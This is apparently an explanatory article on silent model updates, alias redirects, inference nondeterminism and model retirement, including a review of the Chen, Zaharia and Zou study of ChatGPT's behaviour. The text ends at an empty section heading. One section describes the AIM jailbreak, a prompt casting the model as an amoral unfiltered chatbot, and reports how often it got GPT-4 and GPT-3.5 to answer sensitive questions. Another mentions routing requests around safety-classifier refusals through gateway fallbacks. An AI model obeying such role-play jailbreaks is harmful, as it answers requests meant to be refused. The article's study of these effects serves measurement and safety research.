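# Silent API model updates and differences between inference providers

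## What a model name stands for when a model is tested through an API

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. It computes these predictions using billions of trained numbers, called weights. Most people who use the largest models send text over the internet to a company that runs them, through an application programming interface (API). That company is called a provider, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private, but Meta lets anyone who accepts its licence download the weights of its Llama models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counted nine companies competing to run the Llama models for customers.

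Researchers often use APIs to test how accurate models are or whether they will help with something dangerous. They send questions to an endpoint, meaning an address together with a model name, and record the answers. The paper or leaderboard then reports a result under that name. But the answers come from a served model, which is the weights plus all the software, formatting, settings and filters between the question and the answer. The name specifies only some of these. A provider can change the others without telling users at the time (a silent update), and two providers can set up the same downloaded weights differently on the same day.

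### The path of one request

To test whether a model declines a harmful request, a tester sends the API a model name, a list of messages and perhaps a few settings.

The provider's servers first resolve the name to a version. Some names are snapshots, each tied to one fixed version, and others are aliases, which the operator may later point to a newer model. A name's format doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, also undated, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, one of three models in that family.

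The next step is formatting. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so software has to flatten the conversation into one sequence, with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins or ends. The rule for doing this is the chat template, and the right template is the one used in the model's training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make such models perform drastically worse. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The operator can also add a system prompt at this point, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see.

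The token sequence then goes to an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Common engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Providers have commercial reasons to care which engine they use, because engines differ in speed. In the tests in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), SGLang processed the most text per second for both 30-billion-parameter models, while another engine, LMDeploy, had the shortest average wait for a first token. Some providers also store the weights with fewer bits per number (quantization) to save memory. These choices can change the model's answers. *Grounded Inference* (2026) reports secondhand that changing only the engine on identical hardware moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

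The engine's output is a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the first word of the reply could only be "Sure", with a logit of 2, or "Sorry", with a logit of 1, "Sure" would have a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines instead pick the token with the highest logit every time, which is called greedy decoding. A token's log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability at temperature 1 (about −0.31 for "Sure" and −1.31 for "Sorry"). Some endpoints return the logprobs of the few most likely tokens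 along with the text.

The engine draws a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next token, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. In the example, a single request at temperature 1 would have about a one in four chance of getting a reply that opens with "Sorry".

Testers used to set the temperature to zero to remove this randomness, but they can't on many recent models. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, says that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, `top_p` or `top_k`. The last two settings restrict the draw to likelier tokens. Requests that include any of the three still succeed, but the values have no effect. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* also warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models,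 which write out long working before they answer. So "temperature 0" in a methods section may describe a setting that the researchers requested but that had no effect.

Other components can act before or after the model does. A router may decide which machine, or which model, handles the request. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, may block it. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a page for users of another gateway, notes that cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Opus 5 can decline a request and return "refusal" as the reason for stopping. It suggests that developers handle this case or use the gateway's fallbacks to route around it. A tester who counts refusals without checking that reason will attribute the classifier's decisions to the model. If the gateway's fallbacks are switched on, the tester may never see those refusals.

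### Changed weights, changed surroundings, and chance

Suppose the tester sends the same prompts under the same model name a month later and finds that the refusal rate (the share of requests declined) has changed. Researchers call a measured change like this "drift", whatever its cause. Three quite different causes are possible.

The weights may have changed, because an alias now points to a newer snapshot or because the developer trained the model further. People usually mean this when they complain that a model "got worse".

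The weights can also stay the same while something around them changes. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly. Such changes can have larger effects at other companies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The paper also reports a trivial case, in which an endpoint at the provider Chutes returned different tokens with unchanged probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in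 the software that converts between tokens and text.

The remaining possibility is that nothing changed and the output varied by chance. Sampling is the obvious source of chance, and it is easy to handle by sending each prompt many times and averaging the results. The other source, which surprises people more, remains even with greedy decoding.

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced two aids to reproducibility. The first is a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The second is the system fingerprint, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. A new fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether it was the weights. Its example sends one prompt five times with the same seed and temperature zero. All five replies carry the same fingerprint, but they contain four different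 texts. OpenAI now marks the seed parameter as deprecated.

### Why identical requests give different answers

The cause is rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, and they round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

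Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation that the order of operations differs between two identical requests because graphics processors (GPUs) run thousands of threads in parallel and the order depends on which finishes first. It quotes this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, which could not happen if thread timing decided the order. The calculation inside a language model is repeatable in the same sense, provided that the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

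That condition does not hold on a public endpoint. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. When the batch is large, each processor core can sum one row of numbers by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum across several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. Other people's requests therefore change the last digits of a user's logits. This effect depends only on the size of the batch, and no text passes between users. The same reasoning applies to servers that run on other kinds of chip.

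Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the new versions increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning, a slowdown many providers would rather avoid.

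Hardware has the same effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that inference software picks different multiplication routines for different GPU designs. Successive requests to a large service are likely to land on different machines. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one run, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the run paired with it, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on.

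How much numerical noise moves a score depends heavily on the test. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at a common 16-bit precision, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, each worth more than 3 points. It was about 1 point on MATH500, a much larger set. Numerical noise is therefore a good explanation for one prompt that flips from refusal to compliance overnight, but a poor one for a large gap across hundreds of prompts. None of these experiments measured refusals, so the size of the effect on them is a guess. The noise also affects grading when a second model judges the answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists this among the practices that wrongly rely on greedy decoding being repeatable.

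Logprobs show the variation more directly than text does because they change even when the chosen token stays the same, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures them across repeated runs. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025 and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around a steady average. Such fluctuation is random, whereas a lasting shift in the average would suggest that the served model had changed, though not which part of it.

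### What outsiders can check

With a closed model, an outsider can send prompts and read the text that comes back, perhaps with a version name, a reason for stopping and sometimes logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, or 23%, returned logprobs on request. The outsider can't see the template, the engine or any hidden prompt. Only the company and the cloud services it licenses have copies of the model, so the natural comparison for a closed endpoint is with its own past behaviour. This can reveal a change, but not whether the endpoint served the intended model in the first place.

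When a model's weights are open, outsiders can check a provider's endpoint against them. They can download the files, read the published template and run a reference deployment, a trusted copy whose answers they compare with the endpoint's. Gao and colleagues did this for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. But the check takes hardware, and Llama 3.1 405B is so large that most of its users have to go through a provider. A provider's endpoint for an open-weight model is as opaque to them as any other.

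Endpoints that serve open-weight models are not stable either. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is partly because about four in five of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. Adjusted for how long the researchers tracked each provider, the rate was still about one change per year for an open-weight endpoint and one every four years for a closed one, though the closed rate is uncertain because it is based on only three changes.

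When a study sends the same harmful requests to a model from family A and a model from family B, and A refuses more of them, the refusal rates alone can't support the common conclusion that A's developer trained the safer model. The study compared two served models, so the difference may lie in the weights or in how each model was served. A may have had a classifier in front of it that B lacked, or a system prompt with instructions to be careful. B may have run at a third-party host with the wrong chat template, or at a temperature setting that A's endpoint ignored. Either name may also have pointed to a different version by the time anyone tried to repeat the test.

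## How names, dated snapshots and redirects decide which model answers

The operator of an endpoint can change which model a name leads to at any time, so a name guarantees a particular model only as far as the operator's policy does. These policies differ a lot, even between names that look alike.

### Kinds of name

Google distinguishes four kinds of name for its Gemini models. A stable name, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, points to one specific model. A preview name, such as `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025`, points to a model that developers may use in their products but that Google can withdraw with two weeks' notice. An experimental name points to a model that Google releases to collect feedback and doesn't promise to keep available. A "latest" name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, points to the newest release in its line, whether stable, preview or experimental. Google promises an email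 two weeks before it changes which model a "latest" name points to.

"Latest" names can move every few months. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on January 21, 2026 and to `gemini-3.5-flash` on May 19. `gemini-pro-latest` switched to `gemini-3-pro-preview`, also on January 21, and Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* announced a further switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for March 6. The changelog has no entry for March 6, so the notice shows that Google planned the switch but doesn't confirm that it happened. Still, a team that tested `gemini-pro-latest` in February and again in April probably measured two different models. For Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, *Model versions and lifecycle* describes aliases that always point to the latest stable version and therefore exclude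 previews.

A name with no suffix may also switch to a new version. Google pointed `gemini-1.5-flash` at version 002 in November 2024. OpenAI offers many models under both a short name and a dated one, such as `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The choice between them matters because two snapshots of one model can behave quite differently, as GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions did.

Providers don't have to point an alias at a newer model when the old one retires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the undated `claude-sonnet-4-5` retired together with its dated snapshot on November 30, 2026. Anthropic let the name fail instead of redirecting it.

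### What the response reports

Gemini responses include a `modelVersion` field with the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI and Anthropic return a similar field called `model`. When a user requests an alias, this field can show which snapshot answered. Logging it with every answer is easy and would have revealed several of the redirects described below.

OpenAI's system fingerprint can reveal changes that the version name doesn't. If the fingerprint changes between two test runs but the `model` field stays the same, a careful tester would repeat the first run before attributing a new result to the weights. The operator reports both fields itself, so they help catch forgotten aliases and announced redirects but are little use if the operator misreports its model, by mistake or on purpose.

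### The written policies

Anthropic makes the firmest promise, which is not to change the weights and configuration behind a model ID. Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". Other written terms cover how models are retired. Cloud companies that resell access add their own terms. One is Databricks, a data-processing company that hosts models from several developers.

| Operator | Notice before retirement | Requests for the old name afterwards |
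|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | The standard API no longer accepts them |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with a "not found" error |
| Google (Gemini API) | At least 2 weeks for previews | Some go to a newer model |
| Databricks | 30 days, even if the developer gives less | Fail, in some cases after a temporary redirect |

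OpenAI reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Some dates on its list of upcoming shutdowns also seem to conflict with the six-month minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027, whereas GPT-5 got six months. Perhaps OpenAI counts the older models under one of the shorter periods, but it gives no explanation next to the dates.

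The same model can also have different end dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates cover the platforms it operates, while Amazon sets the schedule for Bedrock and Google sets it for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud. A snapshot that has disappeared from Anthropic's API may therefore remain available elsewhere for a while, though a test there runs on a different operator's infrastructure. In 2025, Microsoft warned users of its Azure OpenAI service that some models have a retirement date but no deprecation period before it.

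Databricks has an unusually explicit rule about redirects. If a developer announces a model's retirement only two weeks ahead, Databricks sends requests to a similar version for another two weeks, so that customers get the full 30 days to adapt. It does this only when the replacement has the same price and works with existing code, which usually means a step like 3.0 to 3.1. The redirect is convenient for a company that runs a chatbot, but a researcher who doesn't know the rule and collects data during the extra two weeks will attribute the replacement's answers to the retired model.

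### The Gemini redirect of May 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 as a free experimental model called `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. On April 4 it began selling access under a second name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On May 6 it released a newer version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and redirected all requests for the paid March name to the new version.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the launch post for the new version, presented the redirect as a convenience, with "no action" required from developers who wanted the improved model. Because Google disclosed the change there and in its changelog, this was not a silent update in the strict sense. But Google gave no advance warning, and the disclosure was easy to miss. Simon Willison (2025) writes in *6th May 2025* that he rushed out a release of his own software to support the new name before he read to the end of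 Google's post and learned that the old name already pointed to the new model. He objected to a model ID with a clear date in it suddenly pointing to a brand new model.

Other developers found out when their programs misbehaved. Forum user H_Express collected the complaints in a thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025). One developer had requested the March model and posted the response, which listed the May model in its `modelVersion` field. The prompt had 8,920 tokens and the total was 17,112, so the model had produced exactly 8,192 tokens, the output limit. The developer suspected that the new version had used all its output tokens on hidden reasoning. Another reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. A third, posting later in the thread, had seen the mismatched version name but spent hours looking for a bug in his own code,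 because he expected a wrong model name to produce an error.

H_Express accepted that Google could change or remove preview models without notice, but objected to its doing so under a dated name. H_Express argued that a date in a name had always meant one fixed version at OpenAI, Anthropic and, until then, Google, and that a date was pointless otherwise. H_Express asked Google either to restore the March model or to commit to changing only the models behind names marked "latest". Some participants disagreed. One replied that the March version had never been stable and that it was unrealistic to hold previews to the standards of stable models, and another asked what people thought "not for production" meant.

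Google's written terms mostly favoured the people who disagreed with the complaint. In March 2025 Google told developers that it could swap one experimental model for another without prior notice. The redirected name belonged to a paid preview, not an experimental model, but H_Express conceded that the terms for previews were similar, so Google probably broke no promise. H_Express had the better argument for anyone who wanted to measure the model, though. Public benchmarks often test previews because the stable versions arrive months later, and a result under a dated name is useful only if the date identifies which model was tested.

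The thread also contains evidence that the redirect distorted public results. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, H_Express pointed to a public test of how well models recall long works of fiction. The March model had scored 90% on texts of 120,000 tokens. After the redirect, the chart showed nearly identical, lower scores for the paid March name and the May name, while the free experimental name kept the original high score. Anyone who read only the paid name's row would have thought the March model was much worse than it was. H_Express also reported secondhand that the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found an error in their cost figures for the March model but could no longer rerun the model to correct them.

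The redirect did not apply to the free name, which had the weaker terms. On May 7 a developer asked *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) after getting responses that still reported the March experimental version. Google soon paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand, so developers could no longer reach the March version through the free name either.

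H_Express and others then looked for the March model on Vertex AI. They sent requests with a fixed seed and temperature zero and compared the text, logprobs and token counts, so that they didn't have to rely on the version name in the response. On Vertex AI, the paid March name gave the same outputs as the free March name and completely different outputs from the May name. This is good evidence that both March names led to the same model, because two different models are very unlikely to agree on all three measures. It is weaker evidence that the May name led to a different model, since a single model can give varying answers at temperature zero, but the difference fits the version name Vertex AI returned. Apparently Google was still running the March model for its cloud customers while it sent Gemini API users to a different one.

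Google replied in the thread after eight days, thanking the developers and saying it would take their feedback on dated models into account. In another thread, *Massive Regression* (2025), a product manager for the Gemini API promised to give early notice before any switch and to publish guidelines on endpoint stability once Gemini 2.5 Pro left preview.

Google gave notice of the next redirect. On June 5 it announced that requests for the 05-06 version would go to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro` from June 26, and on that day it redirected both the March and the May names. By then the paid March name had led to three versions in twelve weeks. The notice in the changelog didn't reach everyone. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* (2025), a paying customer complained that the style, detail and correctness of the May version's answers had got worse, and learned from a reply that the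 name now led to the stable model. In November Google announced that it would shut down the old names on December 2, almost seven months after the paid March name had stopped leading to the March model.

Google has continued to redirect names since. On March 9, 2026 it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview but pointed `gemini-3-pro-preview` to version 3.1 instead of letting it return an error. The changelog had announced the shutdown eleven days earlier, which is less than the two weeks' notice Google now promises on its model page, though Google may have emailed customers earlier. On October 8, 2026 Google extended the practice to generally available models when it deprecated `gemini-3.5-flash` and `gemini-3.7-flash` and automatically routed their requests to versions 3.6 and 3.8. The changelog contains no earlier warning for either model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on sale for eight weeks.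 In July Google had used `gemini-3.5-flash` in its documentation as the example of a stable name.

### What pinning a closed model leaves open

If the operator keeps its word, a dated snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the routers, filters and fallback rules around them can still change. The request format can change too. Anthropic removed temperature, `top_p` and `top_k` from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version that contain them now return an error. Someone who wants to repeat an old temperature-zero test on an older Claude model therefore has to pin the API version as well as the snapshot.

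No form of pinning prevents retirement. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, since each model it keeps available takes up hardware. OpenAI instead cited better reliability and a simpler choice of models in a 2026 email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*.

An operator that stops running a model can let requests fail or redirect them to a successor. H_Express guessed that Google chose a redirect because switching off the March name would have broken every program that used it. That is a fair reason when the program is a shop's customer-service bot and the new model is at least as good. One developer in the thread still wanted an error, because a failed request shows immediately that something is wrong, while a redirect can take hours to diagnose. For research, an error is clearly better, because losing some data does less harm than unknowingly including false data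 from a redirect. Google also uses errors, and warns that requests for retired models on Vertex AI typically return one.

### What retirement does to replication

After a provider retires a model, other researchers can still read the recorded answers and grade them again. But they can't ask a follow-up question, fix a mistake in the set-up or compare the old model with its successors on a new test. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its policy.

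Comparisons become impossible to repeat sooner than experiments on a single model, because they need both models. Anthropic's snapshot of Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's snapshot of GPT-5 have dates two days apart in August 2025. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on December 11. So the two could be compared on the developers' own APIs for about a year, which had to cover the original experiment, the writing, any peer review and any attempt by another team to repeat the work.

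In the best-known case, OpenAI told users on March 20, 2023 that it would shut down its Codex models, which wrote computer code, three days later. Many academic papers had used these models, especially `code-davinci-002`. Researchers protested that nobody would be able to reproduce the published results, and OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its access programme for researchers. OpenAI now gives much longer notice, but this only postpones the problem.

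Current schemes for preserving access to retired models are limited. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Preserved weights keep replication possible in principle, but nobody outside the company can use them in the meantime. Access can also narrow before a model retires. To protect capacity, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to customers who had actively used them before. An independent team that has never used Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't rerun a study of it, though the original team may still be able to.

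### Pinning open weights

People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the model is retired, but they still need to pin a version because developers edit the files after release. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open weights, stores each model in a repository with a full history of changes. A developer may correct the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), change the default sampling settings or rewrite the chat template, as Moonshot AI did for its Kimi K2 model. The model's name stays the same after these edits, so software that requests the model by name alone gets the newest files.

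Each saved state of a repository, or commit, has an identifier computed from its contents. A user who gives this identifier as the `revision` when loading the model gets the same files every time. A branch name, such as `main`, or a tag can later lead to different files, because the branch follows the newest commit and the repository's owner can move the tag.

One identifier fixes the weights, tokenizer and template only if they all come from the same repository. Often they don't, because a quantized copy usually sits in a separate repository, sometimes from a different uploader, and some users load their own template. A complete record gives the revision of each part and the version and settings of the inference engine, which no repository contains. Keeping a copy of the files is also wise, because the owner can delete the repository.

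All of this assumes the tester runs the model. A hosted endpoint for the same open-weight model typically accepts only a model name, and the host decides which revision to load and when to replace it.

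## Measured changes in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions

The best-known evidence that versions of a model behave differently comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low and used the default system prompt. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024.

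### Eight tasks and two dates

The revised paper covers eight tasks. The table gives each score in March and then in June, rounded to whole percentages.

| Task | Questions | Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct | 84 → 51 | 50 → 76 |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | 500 | Correct | 84 → 35 | 31 → 48 |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21 → 5 | 2 → 8 |
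| Opinion polls | 1,506 | Answered | 98 → 23 | 94 → 97 |
| Multi-step questions, using a Wikipedia search program | 7,405 | Exact match | 1 → 38 | 23 → 14 |
| Writing code | 50 | Runs as delivered and passes tests | 52 → 10 | 22 → 2 |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 87 → 82 | 54 → 55 |
| Visual puzzles, written as grids of numbers | 467 | Exact match | 25 → 27 | 11 → 14 |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.)

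GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often changed in opposite directions between March and June, and a steady score could hide many changed answers. GPT-3.5's exam score hardly moved, but 28% of its answers were different in June, with about as many new errors as corrected ones.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some disagreement would appear even if nothing had changed. Chen and colleagues measured this variation on the opinion polls by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%, while March and June disagreed on 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls comparing an unchanged model with itself a null test. Without one, a reader can't tell whether, for example, a rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is more than noise.

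The study compared two dated snapshots, from March and June, that OpenAI offered side by side. It shows that the two versions differed, but it does not show whether either snapshot changed after its release, although it is often cited as proof that OpenAI silently changes its models. The differences affected users of the undated alias, but developers who had pinned the March snapshot avoided them until OpenAI withdrew it.

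### Sensitive questions and a jailbreak

For the safety test, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly, such as how to make money while breaking the law. They labelled every response by hand, because software has trouble judging whether a reply answers the question. They then repeated the test with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The one they chose, AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), was the most popular in a large public collection and tells the model to play an amoral chatbot without filters.

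| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Question inside the AIM prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to misuse by both measures. GPT-3.5 answered only six more plain questions out of 100 on the later date, which could plausibly be chance, and the jailbreak worked on it almost every time on both dates.

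Ranking models by refusal rate can be misleading. On plain questions in March, GPT-3.5 looked far safer than GPT-4, giving 2 answers to GPT-4's 21. By June, GPT-4 looked slightly safer, with 5 answers to GPT-3.5's 8. Under the jailbreak, GPT-4 was safer on both dates. A paper that tested only plain questions could therefore have ranked either model as safer, depending on the snapshot, and would have missed how badly GPT-3.5 failed under the jailbreak.

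"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" suggests that OpenAI probably put a stronger "safety layer" into the June version of GPT-4. The paper's data can't show whether this involved changing the weights or adding a filter around the model. GPT-4's average response also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the March version explained at length why it wouldn't help, while the June version often just apologised.

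### What the prime-number test measured

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. This result made the study famous. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with it and called it a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. Many users took the paper as confirmation of their suspicion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied.

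The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither version was really checking whether a number was prime.

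A model that always answers "prime", whatever the number, would score 100% on a test containing only primes. If an update made it always answer "composite", its score would fall to 0%, although it would be no worse at distinguishing primes from composites. On a test that is half primes and half composites, it would score 50% both before and after the update.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and their revised results show how much of the fall came from the choice of numbers.

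| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version behaved almost exactly like a model that always answers "composite". The March version did better than a constant guess, so accuracy still fell by 33 points on the balanced test. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that all four snapshots were equally bad, probably because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Checking only the last digit would identify those correctly, and the March version's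 70% is not much better than that. In one of the examples in Chen and colleagues' paper, its answer wrongly treated 4,323 as not divisible by 3.

There was also a real change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version wrote about 4 characters, enough for "[No]", and the instruction made no difference to its accuracy. The happy-number task shows the same pattern, with average responses falling from 2,164 characters to 10.

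Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper had shown a change in the model's behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. In their distinction, capabilities come from the initial training on huge amounts of text, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, which developers redo regularly. A change in fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from showing an ability that it still has. They also reported that Zaharia, who co-wrote the paper, confirmed that he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation. I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right about capability, since nobody had tested whether a different prompt would get the June version to write out its working.

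Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour can break software built on the API just as badly as a loss of capability, so the distinction between the two matters less to people who rely on the model. It also does little to undermine the refusal results, because a refusal rate measures behaviour.

### Changes in format that look like changes in skill

Formatting caused a similar problem in the coding test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version surrounded its code with the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. The test submitted the whole reply to an automatic judge, which rejected it. After the critique, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and reran the test. GPT-4's score then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code itself had improved. GPT-3.5's corrected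 scores were 46% and 48%.

Formatting can also create an apparent improvement. GPT-4's score on multi-step questions rose from 1% to 38%, at least partly because the search program required replies in a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the program returned an error.

The revision added a direct test of instruction following. Asked to put a yes or no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but failed because it capitalised the word inside them. A second decline is harder to dismiss as a technicality. When asked to avoid the words "sorry" and "as an AI model", GPT-4 did so on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

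### Prompts that got worse after an update

Developers often spend a long time finding a prompt that works well, and a new model version can make that prompt less effective. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied this problem using a common task, deciding whether a comment is toxic. The study tested five models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, with four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the comment, a detailed instruction, and a short instruction with two worked examples. The data were 1,000 comments from news sites and other forums, and 174 discussions from GitHub.

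The study treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gave ten updates and 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations, and by more than 5 points in 33 of those 47. Some pairs skip intermediate models or combine a chat model with an older kind that only continues text, so these figures aren't rates for the updates users went through.

One pair did match a real change behind an alias, when OpenAI moved `gpt-3.5-turbo` from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one. Whether the model seemed to get better or worse depended on the prompt. On the general comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples.

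The accuracy figures have a weakness similar to that of the all-prime test. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than any model with any prompt. Changes in accuracy on this set therefore mostly reflect how often a model labels harmless comments toxic. The paper reports similar results for F1, a score that gives more weight to finding the toxic comments.

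In the GitHub data, which are more balanced, about 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. When Ma and colleagues asked the same question 20 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 64% of the cases that had gone wrong, so most of these were not borderline. They recommend testing each new version on separate groups of examples, because an overall average can hide a new weakness in one group.

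### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

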